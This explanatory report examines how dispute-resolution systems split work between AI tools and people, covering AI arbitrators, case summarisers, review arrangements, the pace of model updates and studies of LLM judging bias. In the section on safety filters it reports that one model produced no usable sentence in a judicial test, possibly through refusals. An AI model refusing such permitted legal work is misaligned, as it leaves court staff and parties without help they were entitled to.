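# Dividing decisions between AI tools and people in dispute resolution as the tools change

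## How disputes are resolved and where AI tools enter

Dispute resolution means the procedures by which people and businesses end a legal disagreement. The best known are court proceedings, and the main alternatives are arbitration, mediation and the complaint systems of online platforms, which lawyers group together as alternative dispute resolution (ADR). In both courts and ADR, people now use software to summarise documents, find law, predict outcomes, propose settlements, draft text and occasionally decide disputes. Whoever runs the procedure therefore has to decide which steps a tool performs, which a person performs, and who has the last word. "Tool" here covers any software that does such work, from a simple online questionnaire to the newest language model.

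### Who decides, and what the decision is worth

In a court, a judge decides the dispute, and the claimant does not need the other side's consent. A defendant who ignores the claim can lose by default. The judgment binds both parties, but the loser can appeal. In an English county court, a party who thinks the judge made a mistake has 21 days to appeal, according to the British government's guide *Make a court claim for money*.

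In arbitration, a private decision-maker takes the place of a judge. The arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, often a clause in the contract they later dispute, and the arbitrator's binding decision is called an award. Courts do not rehear the case. Abbott and Elliott (2023), in *Putting the Artificial Intelligence in Alternative Dispute Resolution*, report the complaint that judges review ADR only in limited instances of misconduct. A court can annul (cancel) an award if the arbitrator behaved improperly or exceeded the powers the parties gave, but generally not because the arbitrator got the facts wrong. An error that an AI tool introduces into an award is therefore harder to remove than the same error in a judgment.

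A mediator talks to both sides and helps them look for terms they can accept, but does not decide the dispute, which continues if they find none. The court requires parties to English claims of £10,000 or less to attend a mediation appointment, and *Make a court claim for money* says that a judge can dismiss the case of a party who stays away or makes no effort to agree. The parties do not have to accept any offer, but an agreement binds them even if they make it orally over the telephone.

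Online platforms vary most in their authority, which can be like a court's or no greater than that of a shop's returns policy. A marketplace such as eBay handles complaints between buyers and sellers under terms that users accept when they sign up. Its ruling usually moves money within the platform and doesn't stop anyone from going to court. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, also online, is a public body that handles small claims of up to $5,000, among other disputes. If the parties cannot settle, a human tribunal member takes over and can make a binding decision.

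### One unpaid invoice, from filing to decision

In May 2026 a freelancer, Tamires Camal Taquidir, won £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business at Wandsworth County Court in London. She prepared the claim with Garfield, a litigation tool belonging to a law firm of the same name. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, had authorised the firm as the first to provide legal services purely through AI. The judgment is unpublished, so public information about the case comes from the firm and the press. The case took an ordinary route, and a tool can act at almost every point along it.

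Dispute resolution begins with *intake*, which means gathering the facts and checking that there is a claim. A Garfield user uploads the invoice and any contract. The system then checks whether the claim is out of time and searches the public register of companies for signs that the debtor is insolvent, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. In British Columbia, the tribunal offers an intake tool called the Solution Explorer, which asks questions in plain language and provides legal information and self-help tools before anyone files a claim. Abbott and Elliott (2024), in *How AI Rules Will Become ADR Rules*, report over 30,000 uses in the year to March 2023, of which only 24% led to a claim. They suggest that the tool may have helped people resolve disputes early, but the count doesn't distinguish those people from people who gave up.

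*Drafting* comes next. Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before action and £50 for a claim form with its supporting particulars, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access*. The user approves each step. If the defendant doesn't respond to the claim, the claimant can ask the court for judgment without arguing the facts. Taquidir's debtor did respond, hiring solicitors and bringing a counterclaim, which Taquidir contested through Garfield.

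A contested claim may call for *research* into the law, and regulators and courts have set different limits on using AI tools for it. The SRA says that Garfield will not be able to propose relevant case law because of the risk of hallucination, which is fluent but false output, such as a judgment that no court ever gave. Singapore's courts allow a tool to help with this step. In *The role of technology in justice systems* (2025), their Chief Justice, Menon, describes Pair Search, which lets anyone search Supreme Court judgments and generates summaries of the cases and their principles. He adds that people without lawyers may need some training in its limits.

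At this stage the claimant would also like to know her chances of winning. *Prediction* tools exist for some standard disputes. Singapore's courts, for example, have algorithms that forecast the outcome of motor accident cases, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. A creditor who reads a forecast can drop the claim or accept half the money, which ends the case even though the forecast itself decides nothing.

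Tools can also work out a *settlement offer*. In 2019 the mediator Graham Ross told the Law Gazette that SmartsettleONE had settled a dispute of about £2,000 over counselling course fees within an hour of its first use, after a telephone mediation had failed. Each party moves a flag along a slider to make offers and secretly marks what it would accept. The software guides them towards a figure both would accept, and favours the party that makes more effort to settle. This was a single case, reported by the man who had introduced the tool to the parties.

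If the parties don't settle, someone has to read the file. In Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals, where parties may not bring lawyers and increasingly submit long WhatsApp exchanges, a language model now summarises the case. The courts gave magistrates access to the tool on 10 September 2025 and parties access on 2 December, according to the Singapore Courts (2025). The launch announcement, *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users*, describes the tool's output as factual and free of case-specific legal advice. But a summary leaves things out, so a magistrate who prepares from one starts with the messages the software selected.

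People alone decided Taquidir's case. Garfield handled the documents, witness statements and trial bundle for about £400 in fees, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). The firm then instructed a junior barrister, who argued the case at a three-hour trial with witnesses and cross-examination. The judge found for Taquidir and dismissed the counterclaim. Elsewhere, tools have come closer to making the decision. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator prepares an award, which a human arbitrator must correct and issue. Both parties must first agree to use it, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*.

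It is less clear than the headlines suggest how much of the pre-trial work was done without lawyers. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* reported that no lawyer handled it. But the SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces, and Garfield's co-founder Philip Young, a litigator, told Legal Futures at the launch that he was checking every document in live claims and would switch to samples once he was confident of the results.

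### Three kinds of tool

The oldest tools are expert systems, which reason through if-then rules that people write by hand, such as "if the debt fell due more than six years ago, the claim is probably too late." The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built a prototype in the 1970s and 1980s to support product liability settlements in California. Its researchers modelled how litigators and insurance adjusters reasoned about hypothetical disputes and, as Abbott and Elliott recount, needed several thousand rules for one narrow field. But a user could follow the decision tree from the facts to the result and see how each rule affected it. The RAND team found vague legal terms hard to capture, since whether someone behaved reasonably can depend on small differences in context.

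The large dispute systems that eBay and PayPal ran in the early 2000s also worked on rules, as does the Solution Explorer. CBABC's *What is the Solution Explorer*, from British Columbia's branch of the Canadian Bar Association, calls the tool a basic form of artificial intelligence, while The Legal Education Foundation describes the same tree of questions and says that no artificial intelligence is involved. For dividing a case between software and people, the label matters less than the fact that the rules stay the same until a person rewrites them.

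To build a statistical predictor, developers collect past cases and use a training program to find patterns that connect the facts with the outcomes, instead of writing the rules themselves. Steffek, Sumida and colleagues, in *Dispute Resolution Transformed by Technology*, explain how Cambridge law students did this with decisions of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles British consumers' complaints against financial firms. The students had about 100,000 decisions on payment protection insurance, a product that lenders had widely mis-sold alongside loans, and used 10,000 of them for training. A text search labelled a decision as a loss for the consumer if its last sentence contained "unsuccessful" or "not successful". A neural network then predicted each outcome from the facts, compared its prediction with the label, adjusted the weight it gave to different factors, and repeated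 this many times.

In October 2017 the students tested the finished predictor against more than 100 commercial lawyers, on real cases with the outcomes removed. The predictor was right 87% of the time and the lawyers 62%. This is a strong result for a narrow task, which was to match what the ombudsman had actually decided. A consistent mistake by the ombudsman would therefore have counted as the right answer. The lawyers also had no special expertise in the subject, according to the press report that Abbott and Elliott cite. The gain in accuracy came with a loss of transparency that the RAND prototype had avoided, because the network derived its own factors and weights in combinations too complex for its makers to follow fully.

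Large language models are also neural networks, but their makers train them on enormous collections of general text to predict how a text continues. The resulting models can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft, following instructions in everyday language. Courts adopted them quickly because they no longer needed thousands of rules or a stock of labelled decisions to try a tool at a new step. In early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla García, asked it whether an autistic minor was exempt from paying for therapy, and included its replies alongside his own ruling. Singapore's courts signed an agreement with the start-up Harvey that August, introduced machine translation of small-claims documents in December 2024, and added summaries nine months later.

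The older kinds are still in use. Garfield combines a language model with an expert system that follows the court's procedural rules. Singapore's courts chose decision trees that they had validated with actuaries for a planned platform that will suggest maintenance payments in family cases. Menon states that the platform does not currently use a language model.

### Two meanings of "learns quickly"

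People say that all these newer tools learn quickly, which can mean two different things. One is that a tool may learn from the cases it handles. SmartsettleONE does this on a small scale, as its algorithms learn the two parties' bidding tactics and priorities during the negotiation. A predictor that adjusted its weights after every new judgment would do it on a large scale, so later users would face a different tool from earlier ones even though nobody had released a new version. European lawmakers had this possibility in mind when they proposed new product liability rules. The draft quoted by Abbott and Elliott includes a product's ability to "acquire new features or knowledge" after sale among the things that can make it defective.

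The other meaning is that the maker keeps replacing the underlying model. The model stays the same from one case to the next until a new version arrives, and then the same file can produce different output. The students' predictor had finished its training before the contest began. The American Arbitration Association also trained its AI Arbitrator before using it in real proceedings, on past construction awards and examples labelled by experts. It now publishes numbered release notes, including one for Release 1.6.

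The AI tools now used in dispute resolution appear to change mostly when their makers replace one version with another. This judgement is based on how a handful of operators describe their tools and on how language models ordinarily work (a conversation does not alter the underlying model), not on a count of the tools in use. For a case, any change that alters a tool's output counts as an update, including retraining, a reworded instruction or new documents. Pair Search, for example, can return a different answer after someone adds last month's judgments, even if the model has not changed.

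### Why this is a problem for rules

A person who files a claim or signs an arbitration clause relies on some idea of how the case will run. Procedural rules are useful to that person only if they are known in advance, and fair only if they treat like cases alike. This applies to the division of work between AI tools and people, which is also a procedural rule. But the reason for choosing a particular division is usually a fact about a tool, such as that it summarises messages accurately or invents case law, and an update to the tool can make that fact false.

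Menon illustrates the difficulty with an experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School and the Boston Consulting Group, involving 758 of the firm's consultants. AI improved the consultants' work on tasks within its abilities and made it worse on tasks outside them. The boundary was jagged, so people could not easily guess which side a task was on. Court work differs from consulting, and Menon expects the boundary to vary between fields. He worries that it is also "constantly shifting", so a court has to find out where it lies at any given moment.

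The SRA bars Garfield from citing case law because of the risk of hallucination. If a later version cited cases more reliably than most junior lawyers, the bar would deny small creditors useful help. If the same version became worse at judging whether a claim is out of time, which Garfield is allowed to do, those creditors would be exposed to an error that nobody considered when granting the permission. The SRA could change what Garfield may do with every update, except where the law reserves a step for people. But then two freelancers with identical invoices who filed a month apart could go through different procedures, and neither could have known in advance which one would apply.

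Keeping the same division of decisions between AI tools and people does not guarantee equal treatment either. The two freelancers could go through the same steps under the same rule and still receive different summaries or forecasts because the tool's version changed between their cases. An operator can prevent this by keeping one version in service, but then everyone who files gets the old version's mistakes, including those its maker has since corrected.

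## Ways of dividing a case between a tool and a person

Courts and arbitration bodies divide cases between tools and people in four main ways. A tool can assist a person at set steps, draft a decision for a person to review, decide first and leave appeals to a person, or take some cases while people take the rest. A procedure may combine several of these. Each arrangement relies on different assumptions about the tool and the people around it, so they can fail in different ways.

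### The tool assists at set steps

The most cautious arrangement leaves the decision with the judge and gives the tool specific tasks. The case summaries in Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals work this way, and so does much of the AI use in American courts. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes a review of that use by Daniel Ho of Stanford's RegLab and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow. Ho and Lyng-Olsen found judges and their staff asking language models to put the key events of a case in order or to search text and video exhibits. They considered these uses lower-risk than others they found, which included translation, transcription, legal analysis and forecasts of how a case might end.

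A 2026 survey of US federal judges gives some idea of how common this is. Of the 502 judges in its random sample, 112 replied. About 60% of respondents had used AI, but only 22.4% of respondents used it weekly or daily, so most users were occasional. Chance alone could move the 60% by about nine points either way, but the 390 judges who didn't reply are a bigger source of uncertainty. If none of them had used AI, the share for the whole sample would be about 13%. That is an extreme assumption, but judges interested in AI may well have been more likely to reply.

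Even a very narrow job given to a tool can matter a great deal. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, was considering whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" extended to an in-ground trampoline. Dictionaries hadn't helped him much, so he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word and then whether installing the trampoline would count, and it answered yes. Other factors decided the case, but otherwise the meaning of the word could have determined who paid.

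Newsom proposed that judges treat language models' answers as one piece of evidence among several and publish both their questions and the replies. He later said he was "spooked" to find that the models could give slightly different answers to the same question, though he concluded that the variation resembled the way real people speak. Ho objects that a language model isn't a reference work for American English. The people who fine-tune a model influence its output, and a judge can't see the choices they made.

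A list of permitted steps limits what the tool does, but not how much the decision comes to depend on it. Even a timeline can leave out the one message that matters, as Singapore's case summaries can. Feiner reports that in 2025 at least two federal judges had to apologise for orders containing made-up facts from generative AI. These errors got through even though the judges had kept the decision for themselves.

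### The tool drafts and a person reviews

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is an unusually well documented example of this arrangement. The association built it with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Akin Gump. It runs on OpenAI's language models. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the tool was taking two-party construction disputes of up to $25,000 that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. The association has since opened it to commercial cases.

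The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force from February of that year, set out the procedure. It begins with the *opt-in*, in which the claimant files online and pays $2,500 to cover the association's administrative fee and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent then has 10 business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if there is an existing agreement to use the association.

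The rules call the AI Arbitrator's output a "preliminary decision", but the American Arbitration Association's website says that only the human arbitrator decides. The parties can choose either a binding award or an advisory one. Until recently, the filing screen selected a binding award by default. The Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list this as a defect, and users now have to make the choice themselves.

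The parties then file their *submissions*. The claimant has 10 business days to file a statement with evidence and legal authority, the respondent has 10 to answer, and the claimant has 10 more to reply. A counterclaim costs another $2,500 and allows the respondent one further reply. There are no witnesses, and neither the tool nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside these documents.

The *party check* comes next. The software breaks each claim into the elements the claimant has to prove, matches them with the evidence, and produces a timeline and a summary of the case. Each side can correct the description of its own documents and comment on the summary. Bridget McCormack, the association's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that she had undervalued this step at first, and that parties like to know somebody has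 understood their case.

Showing the parties the summary is also a useful check, because a builder will probably notice if it omits his main invoice. But the parties never see the tool's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't catch a bad argument in either.

For the *appointment*, the software selects one human arbitrator from the association's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any connection with the parties. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the software selects another. The software therefore selects the person who will review its work, but the association controls the roster and can disqualify anyone on it.

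As Feiner describes the tool, the arbitrator first clicks through a series of screens and confirms or edits each key issue, such as whether the parties had a valid contract. The tool then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis. After these steps, the tool drafts an award with reasons and amounts, drawing on handbooks in which human arbitrators explain how they evaluate a case.

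In the final review, the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The draft becomes an award when the arbitrator signs it, which the rules require within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties then have 10 business days to ask for corrections of typing or arithmetic errors, but the arbitrator can't reopen the merits.

### What the association claims, and what it has not published

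The American Arbitration Association advertises that its tool cuts costs by 35 to 45% and resolves cases 20 to 25% faster. These are its own figures, and they appear to rest on very little real use. The association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* attributes similar figures, about 35% and 20%, to early testing during the pilot. The tool had one case on its docket when The Verge interviewed McCormack in early 2026, and as of March it had produced no awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association's current page repeats the percentages without giving a number of cases.

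The figures for time saved are also hard to reconcile. According to Akin Gump, the association projected that a case that usually takes 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a cut of 40 to 50%, which is about twice the advertised figure. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, the periods for the response, the submissions and the award add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the parties' check of the summary. A faster result therefore depends partly on the parties filing early, which the software can't make them do.

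A guide to the American Arbitration Association's procedures provides a partial baseline for cost. In 2024 an arbitrator in an ordinary construction fast-track case received a flat $1,750. Administrative fees were extra, so a total of $2,500 may well be cheaper. But the association does not break down its percentages, and it is unclear whether they include what the parties spend on lawyers.

Accuracy matters more than either. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a slide presentation, the association tested the tool on completed cases before the launch, with "human parity" as the benchmark. The association gave no results, but it told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the tool as with another human arbitrator. That is reassuring only if human arbitrators rarely disagree, and the association didn't say how often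 they do. Even if the rates of disagreement are equal, the tool and human arbitrators may be wrong in different kinds of case. Two arbitrators who misread contracts will probably misread different ones, while one version of a tool may make the same mistake in every similar case.

The human review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the association has published little about how thorough that review is. The association says an experienced arbitrator validates every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. A lawyer writing on Mondaq points out that there is no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must examine the submissions and the award. The rules require a review of the draft but set no minimum time for it and don't oblige the arbitrator to open the exhibits.

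The association's general guidance on AI calls for independent judgment and for checking outputs against trusted sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. It is less clear how arbitrators can do this in a case with a five-day deadline. Part of the promised saving comes from reading less, since the arbitrator starts with a summary instead of the hundreds of pages an ordinary case may involve.

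The law firm Travers Smith has suggested that parties would like to know, for each case, whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the tool's decision. The association monitors its arbitrators' edits, so it could presumably publish how often those edits change the winner or the amount awarded. A party who suspects that the arbitrator simply signed the draft has few ways to find out, because the rules bar parties from calling the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any court case about the arbitration.

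A rule that an arbitrator must review every issue works only if the software enforces it correctly. The July 2026 release notes describe two faults that the association fixed. One let arbitrators move on to the amounts of the award before they had completed the required feedback on the key issues. The other let the tool use its analysis of an issue before the analysis was complete. Nothing in the notes indicates that either fault affected a real award. Another fault, which remained in July, could make the case page wrongly report that the claimant had submitted no position statement.

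The rules in force on the day of filing govern the whole case, so the parties know which rules apply, but the rules do not fix the version of the software in the same way. An update between the filing and the award could change the draft that the arbitrator receives, and the parties would not necessarily know.

### The tool decides first and a person hears appeals

Under this arrangement, the tool's decision takes effect unless somebody contests it. The best-established example is Germany's payment order procedure, which predates today's language models. A creditor can apply to a court for a payment order, and Section 689 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows the court to process the application by machine. The software checks that the application is complete and plausible, but not whether the debtor owes the money.

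The debtor then has two weeks to object. If the debtor objects, the dispute can go to a judge, who considers it from the beginning. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which the debtor has another two weeks to contest. As with an appeal, a person looks at the merits only if someone asks, although in this case no judge has ruled yet.

Sending only contested cases to a judge makes good use of human time when most claims are sound and most debtors know it. The judge can also study each case properly, whereas the AI Arbitrator's reviewer has to look at every case. But a wrong decision stands unless the person it harms contests it. Someone who stays silent may accept the debt, but may also have misunderstood the letter, missed the deadline or decided that the sum wasn't worth contesting.

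Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 120 of them wrong. If people appeal a quarter of those mistakes and every appeal succeeds, 30 are corrected and 90 remain. The operator sees 30 successful appeals in 1,000 cases and may conclude that the tool is 97% accurate, when the true figure is 88%.

An update can make this worse without anyone noticing. If the old version's mistakes mostly hurt companies with lawyers, and the new version's mostly hurt individuals without them, errors could rise while appeals fell. An operator who judged the new version by its appeals would think it was an improvement. The remedy is for people to check a random sample of uncontested decisions, though this uses some of the time the arrangement was meant to save.

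### Some cases go to the tool and some to a person

The remaining option is to sort cases at the start. The AI Arbitrator does this through its entry conditions. It takes only claims for money between two parties, and it can't give binding awards in California. The association can also remove any case it thinks doesn't suit the platform. Everything else goes to traditional arbitration. A person still reviews the cases it takes, whereas in pure sorting the tool would decide its share alone.

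Conditions like these are easy to apply and for the parties to understand, but they are only a rough guide to how hard a case is. A small claim with no witnesses can be hard to decide if it depends on whether "ok, go ahead" in a text message was a promise to pay for extra work.

A more exact approach is to compare what each option can be expected to cost. A case should go to a person when

(tool's error rate − human error rate) × cost of a wrong decision > cost of human time.

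The left side is the average harm a person would avoid by making fewer mistakes than the tool, and the right side is the cost of that person's time. If a wrong decision costs $2,000 and the person's time costs $150, a person is worth the money only if the tool's error rate is more than 7.5 percentage points higher than the person's (150 / 2,000 = 0.075).

Suppose people get 8% of these cases wrong and the tool gets 20% wrong. With that 12-point gap, having a person decide a case prevents $240 of expected harm and costs $150, so the case goes to a person. If a new version lowers the tool's error rate to 12%, the gap shrinks to four points and a person would prevent only $80 of expected harm, so the same case now stays with the tool.

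The error rate used should be the one for the kind of case in question, because an average can mislead. Suppose the new version's 12% combines a 6% error rate on unpaid invoices, which make up three-quarters of the cases, with a 30% error rate on claims about defective work, which make up the rest. If people get 8% of each kind wrong, the tool should keep the invoices and people should take the defective-work claims. An operator who looked only at the average would leave all the cases with the tool.

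The formula is useful mainly because an operator has to state its assumptions to use it. The error rates are usually unknown. Many disputes have no agreed right answer, and the Cambridge students got round this only by treating the ombudsman's decision as correct. Even with agreed answers, a tool that made 12 mistakes in 100 test cases could have a true error rate from about 7% to 20%, a range that includes the 15.5% line in this example.

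The operator pays for the human time, but a wrong decision mostly harms one of the parties, so an operator that counted only its own expenses would send nearly everything to the tool. Even when the operator counts everyone's costs, the formula puts small claims at a disadvantage. If a wrong decision costs $500 instead of $2,000, the formula assigns the case to a person only when the tool is more than 30 points worse. Yet losing $500 may be more serious for someone with a low income than losing $2,000 is for someone wealthier.

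The formula leaves out consent and legitimacy, so it could assign a case to a tool even if both parties objected. The association's opt-in prevents this. People may also reasonably care how a decision is made as well as whether it is right. Feiner describes a 2022 experiment in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology in which participants rated hypothetical proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. But they also thought it fairer to speak to an AI judge than to have no chance to speak. So the loss of legitimacy probably depends on the alternative, and a claimant who can't afford any other procedure may see it differently from one who can. McCormack herself would keep criminal cases and citizens' claims against the government in public courthouses, however well a tool performed.

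### Sending part of a case to a person

Assigning a whole case to either a tool or a person can be wasteful, because a tool may handle nine questions in a dispute well and the tenth badly. In *When Should Humans Step In*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing which questions to send to a person. A language model first assesses every factor in a document. A person then assesses a limited number of them, and a statistical model combines the two sets of assessments into a recommendation. A human decision-maker makes the final decision.

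In the simplest version of the method, the value of asking a person about one factor is

(how strongly the new information affects the outcome)² × (how much the person's answers vary in ways that the tool's output doesn't predict).

Both parts have to be large, because there is no point in asking a person about something that won't affect the result, or about something where the tool's output already shows what the person would say. The size of the disagreement between tool and person is therefore a poor guide to when to ask. If a tool values every repair 20% too high, the statistical model can correct for it. A tool that scores whether the customer approved the extra work is less useful if it gives nearly the same score in every case, even if that score is close to the human average, because its scores don't help distinguish one case from another.

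Tan and colleagues tested this on academic peer review, not legal disputes. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and divided the assessment of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of its evidence. Three fairly cheap language models assessed each aspect. The goal was to predict the average score a paper's reviewers gave it. With human assessments of only three aspects, the average error was within 0.013 of the error with all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how far the model and the reviewers disagreed, worked substantially worse.

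The result is encouraging, but the researchers didn't ask reviewers about three aspects. They had a language model extract the human assessments from existing reviews, and they warn that this probably makes their error figures look better than they would be in real use. The simple formula also assumes that factors add up, which is roughly true of a paper's overall score but often not of legal questions. A claim that is out of time fails however good the evidence is, so a court would need the more general version of the method, which doesn't make that assumption but requires more estimation.

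An update would affect this arrangement too, since a new model might match human judgment better on one question and worse on another. An operator would have to test each new version on past cases to learn which questions to send to a person. The test would require a record of how people had answered every question in those cases, which a judgment or award that gives only brief reasons may not contain.

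## How quickly the tools change, and what tests of them show

How often an operator has to repeat such a test depends on how often the tool changes, which the operator doesn't always decide. A tool built on a language model has at least four parts that can change separately: the model, its instructions for handling a case, the documents it consults, and the safety filters that stop it from answering some requests.

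### Who controls each part

The operator usually controls the instructions and the documents. For example, the American Arbitration Association can revise the handbooks that its AI Arbitrator draws on, and Singapore's courts can choose when to add new judgments to Pair Search. If the operator buys a finished product, the supplier may make these changes instead, and the operator has to learn about them from the supplier's release notes.

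An operator who rents access to a model can choose among the versions on offer, but the company that owns the model decides how long each version stays available. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A month later, *Which OpenAI Model for Legal Work?* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, listed the older models that business customers could still use in ChatGPT. Most remained, though an administrator might have to switch them back on. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini-high were gone. A firm that had spent the summer testing GPT-4.1 on its contracts would have had to start again with another model. An operator can avoid this by running a model with published weights on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the system and install any improvements itself.

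A change of model can also alter how much of a file the tool reads. Debevoise put the limit for GPT-5's main version at about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), or roughly 190 pages. Above that limit, the system might reject the request or drop the earliest text, which in a construction dispute may well be the contract.

Safety filters are mostly the model maker's choice too, and they can affect one kind of case but not others. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave invented cases to five models from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 set damages in an employment discrimination case, but it produced no usable sentence for an embezzler in up to 30 attempts. Liu counted refusals, blocked replies and answers without a number together, so the cause could have been a filter or the model's training. Either way, court staff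 would suddenly have to handle those cases themselves.

### The pace, and the time courts need

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index of what AI models can do. In 2026 it found that the lead had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

Courts take much longer to start using a tool. Singapore's courts introduced machine translation 16 months after signing with Harvey, and case summaries 25 months after signing. At the pace Epoch measured, the lead would change about ten times in 16 months and about 15 times in 25.

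The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. A court doesn't have to adopt every new leading model, and the Singapore dates include time spent building the tools as well as testing them and writing rules. But a court that skips most new models still has to switch when the maker withdraws the one it uses. By then the replacement may be several generations ahead of anything the court has tested.

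Research is slow as well. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago published a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge in January 2025 and last revised it that October, two months after GPT-5 came out. Trials in working courts take longer still, and JudgeGPT, the tool used in one of them, was generations old when the results appeared. Anyone who uses published evidence to divide cases between AI tools and people is therefore usually relying on tests of an older tool.

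### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes prosecution. The file contained the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion. Its four versions varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

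This design separates the effect of precedent from the effect of sympathy for the defendant. Someone who only applies the law should change their vote when the precedent changes, regardless of how sympathetically the defendant is portrayed. GPT-4o did this, whereas the judges responded to sympathy and showed no strong response to precedent. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions in several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

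The original researchers also gave the case to 91 law students at elite universities, who followed precedent, as GPT-4o later did. The abstract in Open Legal Blog Archive's *Experimental judicial decisionmaking studies external validity* (2023) describes the judges' and students' results as "diametrically opposed". But the samples were small. If the researchers split the judges evenly, only about eight saw each version of the file, so the experiment is better evidence that the two groups differed than of how strongly sympathy affects judges.

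Posner and Saran then gave GPT-5 a problem in choice of law, the branch of law that determines which state's law applies to a dispute with links to several states. They borrowed this experiment too, from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and the accident and the parties' shared home state pointed to the law of Kansas or Nebraska. As in the war crimes appeal, the researchers also varied which party appeared more sympathetic.

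One of the two courts chose the law by a fixed rule, which applies the law of the place of the accident. The other used a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, and that can be the parties' home state. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

With only two states to choose from, a score of 52% could come from guesswork or from habit. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right under the rule and wrong under the standard, and would score about 50% overall. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog, the original researchers report some sign of this habit: judges who should have used the standard tended to decide as if the rule applied. But they also found decisions under the rule less predictable than they had expected,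 so habit probably isn't the whole explanation. With 61 judges, chance alone could also move the figure by about 13 points either way.

The two experiments suggest that two generations of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, both tended to apply the stated law and ignore the rest. They don't measure progress from one model to the other, because the tasks differ and neither model took both. Both experiments also left out much of a judge's work, since all the facts were in the file and nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying.

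### Sentencing by retired judges

*Judge AI* compares how models and judges respond to the law, while *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the numbers they produce. In the second study, 123 retired judges and three families of models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) proposed sentences in two fictional criminal cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the models three kinds of instruction: a plain request, a request with examples, and a request to reason step by step.

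The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Consistency matters in civil cases too, because two people with the same injury can reasonably expect similar damages. The study's claim about accuracy is weaker. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average instead and found that every model came closer to it than the judges did. They argue that a model that passes this test is also closer than the judges to any plausible correct answer.

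A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically are, yet further from the right sentence. If three judges give 4, 6 and 11 years, their average is 7, and they miss it by 2.7 years on average. A model that always gives 8 years misses it by only one. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the model is wrong by 3 years, while the judges are wrong by an average of 2.7, and two of them by only one. Closeness to the average is good evidence of accuracy only if the judges' mistakes cancel out, and they won't if most judges are too harsh.

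### Successive versions on the same task

To learn what an update does, researchers have to give the old and new versions the same cases. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases from an earlier study of people. They varied the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence and whether the model had to give an interim view on guilt before its final decision, neither of which should affect the verdict.

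The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o. Having to give an interim view also affected it, though not in the same way as it affects people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Rewording the instructions according to current advice didn't reliably remove these effects from either model.

Both effects could matter in civil cases. In the American Arbitration Association's procedure, the claimant files first, and the tool analyses each issue before it drafts an award. Tests on criminal vignettes can't establish that the same bias would appear in this procedure, but an operator could check by running a file twice, once with the documents in reverse order. If the old version needed that check, the GPT-5.2 result is a reason to keep running it after an update, even if the new version is better.

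The law firm Linklaters has recorded a larger improvement across several generations of models. Its *LinksAI English law benchmark* contains 50 questions from ten areas of practice, hard enough to require a specialist about two years after qualifying. In October 2023 the best of four models scored 4.4 out of 10. When Linklaters repeated the test in February 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4, with marked gains in the substance of the answers and the accuracy of citations. The firm still advised against using the models for English legal advice without expert supervision.

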